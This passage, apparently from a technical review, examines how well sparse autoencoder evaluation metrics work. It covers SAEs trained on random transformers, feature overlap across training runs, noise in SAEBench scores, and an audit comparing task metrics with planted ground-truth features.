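In probing, random encoders still score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In Chanin's test, an SAE with random weights and a matching L0 scored 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE, so a score of 0.75 on that test would be almost no evidence of learning.

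### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations, had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and tested how well the descriptions identified the words the latents fired on.

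On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. On the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher by a clearer margin. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

A random network can produce readable latents because text already has sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

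$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which has the same feature strengths $z$ and new directions. An SAE could then correctly find a latent for each common word, even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it. On this explanation, the interpretability scores are right about readability. The mistake is to treat readability as evidence of learned computation.

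The latents did differ in how many kinds of token (words or pieces of words) they fired on. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on more varied tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In randomised networks, they mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can fail to show what extra SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

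The board-game SAEs did much worse on a model with random weights, probably because the position of a knight is not written in the move list and the network has to compute it. Tests built on variables that a network must compute are harder to pass by accident than tests built on words.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If a model has a single list of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

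Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends reporting stability across runs alongside reconstruction.

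These figures rule out the idea that each run finds the same complete list of features, but they don't show that the unshared latents are wrong. If Llama had 400,000 equally important features and each SAE found 131,072 of them at random, two perfectly accurate SAEs would share only about a third of their latents. Real SAEs favour frequent features rather than choosing at random, but some of the disagreement could arise this way.

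Disagreement can also occur because the data does not single out one set of directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted directions poorly. Different runs could recover the same plane but not the same directions within it, even though the true features existed.

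Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing four times as many of them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. Yet the unstable latents' directions covered much the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises from a crowded subspace.

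SAEs can agree across runs and still be wrong. In a small planted model with 16 features in 8 dimensions, *Position* found that agreement closely tracked true recovery, and that TopK SAEs did far better than L1 SAEs (an MCC of 0.97 against 0.63). But on language models, Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. On GPT-2, 81% of the latents in one L1 SAE were stable, compared with 52% in the main TopK SAE. Yet L1 SAEs had the lowest MCC on SynthSAEBench at its standard settings.

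Stability is still useful as a control because it can reveal failures that automated interpretability could miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across runs collapsed, although some descriptions of the latents still scored well.

Two SAEs can get similar downstream scores with hardly any features in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Many SAEBench scores barely changed or fluctuated irregularly over this range, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the reference.

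### Repeating the same evaluation

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. He evaluated the same public Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two single evaluations then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so a 95% test has to multiply this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

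$$2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Original probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
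| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so comparing two SAEs on one run each would be nearly useless unless one scored far higher. The original probing test with one latent is also too noisy to detect small differences. If each score came from a single evaluation, the gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder would be too small to distinguish from noise, so a near-tie on this measure is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

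These thresholds cover only the randomness of the evaluation, such as which examples it uses, and not the additional randomness from retraining the SAE. The noise also varied by up to a factor of about two among the four SAEs that Chanin tested, so the table is a rough guide for other SAEs.

### Scores during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Most measures improved with training, but targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal often got worse. Targeted probe perturbation rose in all four SAEs when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, and fell in all four when it removed 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal also fell in all four at 50 or more. Even with 10 latents removed, it fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

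He argues that a measure of quality should not fall as an SAE trains. This is reasonable early in training, but he calculated these trends only from 100 million tokens onward, when the SAEs had already learned a good deal and further training could do real harm. For example, Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases with longer training, and an SAE whose general latents have lost cases to narrower ones might really be worse at removing a broad concept. The decline is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the measures are wrong.

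To test whether the measures could distinguish similar SAEs, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary the loss included at each step. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant rather than from the training seed or fluctuations during training. The choice of variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand cases. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The others were RAVEL and two settings of the newer probing test.

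The four variants may have been almost equally good, in which case the other measures should not have separated them. But researchers often compare SAEs that differ this little. Different measures' rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs. Someone who picks a variant by its score on a single measure may therefore be relying on noise.

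### Scores compared with planted features

A repeatable measure can still track the wrong thing, so for the last part of the audit Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where he could compare task scores with how well each SAE recovered the true features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs at seven values of L0. He also built a perfect dictionary, which contained the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and gave their exact strengths.

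The tasks imitated those in SAEBench. For probing, a classifier had to detect a planted feature or a combination of planted features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both on". The combinations represent human concepts that don't correspond to a single feature of the model. Targeted probe perturbation used groups of four sibling features from the same tree, and spurious correlation removal used pairs of features from different trees.

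The table gives the rank correlation between each task score and the MCC, where 1 means that both put the 35 SAEs in the same order:

| Task | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing for combinations (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
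| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, especially on combinations. It tracked the F1 score less well, probably because the classifier sets its own threshold for each latent. A latent that fires weakly when its feature is absent lowers the F1 score but doesn't necessarily harm the classifier.

Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify bad SAEs but is poor at ranking good ones.

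At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation was essentially uncorrelated with the MCC. Its correlation with F1 was −0.69, so SAEs whose latents were better detectors tended to score lower. Its correlation with the MCC was stronger on features the SAEs had no room to represent (+0.42) than on those they could represent. Chanin suspects that the metric responds to mixtures of the two kinds of feature.

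Spurious correlation removal did well when the test removed 10 latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. When the test removed 50 or more, better dictionaries tended to score worse.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five SAEBench measures, including these two, so that result now depends more on absorption, RAVEL and a small lead in probing. This only partly weakens the result, because Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents in the spurious correlation test, and at that setting the test's scores still correlated positively with recovery.

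### Judging task metrics by a planted model

This part of the audit is somewhat circular. Researchers turned to tasks on real models partly because nobody knows how realistic planted data is, yet the audit uses planted data to judge those tasks. When a task score conflicts with the planted truth, the task may be a bad measure, or the planted model may lack something that makes the task work on a language model.

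Chanin examined this by changing the planted model. Among trained SAEs, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the MCC was +0.65 on the standard version. It was +0.30 when the features fired half as often, −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often, and +0.90 when their strengths varied 2.5 times as much. He concludes that spurious correlation removal is an unreliable measure, because its relation to quality changes so much between reasonable versions of the same model.

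Each of the three new figures comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of the change from +0.90 to −0.10 could be chance. Chanin argues that the random choice of tasks cannot explain it, but the small number of SAEs might. If the change is real, it weakens the case for the audit as well as the measure, because we can then infer little about Gemma from a correlation of +0.65 on one planted model.

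The case against targeted probe perturbation also depends on the model version. With the perfect dictionary and the deliberately broken SAEs included, its correlation with the MCC was +0.18 on the standard model and between +0.65 and +0.77 on the other three. These higher figures overstate how well the measure ranks SAEs, because four of the nine SAEs in each of those comparisons were perfect or broken and so easy to rank. Even so, the noise between repeated evaluations is a stronger reason than the near-zero correlation to avoid the measure at 10 latents.

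The perfect dictionary's low score is much harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on estimating a correlation. On SynthSAEBench, the perfect dictionary scores lower on spurious correlation removal than an SAE whose MCC is below 0.8, which wouldn't happen if the metric measured recovery. This happens even though the features are linear and sparse, as SAEs assume. Missing features can't explain the result, because the perfect dictionary contained every feature the tasks used. Language models might differ in a way that restores the right order, but anyone arguing this would have to identify the difference and show that it matters. Like the four-feature model of absorption, though, this result is only a counterexample.

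One possible cause is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. In the perfect dictionary, one or two latents represent the unwanted feature, so removing ten also removes eight or nine others that the classifier may need. In a worse SAE, the unwanted feature may be spread over all ten, so removing them does less harm to other features. This could also explain why better dictionaries scored worse when the test removed more latents, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

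If this explanation is right, spurious correlation removal may still measure usefulness correctly, because someone who wants to remove a concept by switching off exactly ten latents might be better off with the wrong dictionary.

Sparse probing's result of +0.87 shows only that the measure can track recovery when concepts are simple combinations of planted features. Gemma's concepts may have a different structure, and Chanin accepts that a measure could pass all his checks and still be biased on a real model.

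The audit could not apply this test to automated interpretability, which needs real text for a language model to describe, or to RAVEL, which needs a real model whose answers can change. Both metrics were fairly repeatable, but neither has been compared with known quality in this way. The audit also left out the absorption measure, because it diagnoses one specific fault, and the test of removing dangerous knowledge, because it needs chat models.

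The metrics can also be partly checked without planted data by scoring broken SAEs on a real model. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the Gemma SAE, RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell to about zero. All three can therefore detect a badly wrong decoder. But the soft-frozen decoder scored the same on RAVEL as a trained one, so RAVEL may not detect smaller errors.
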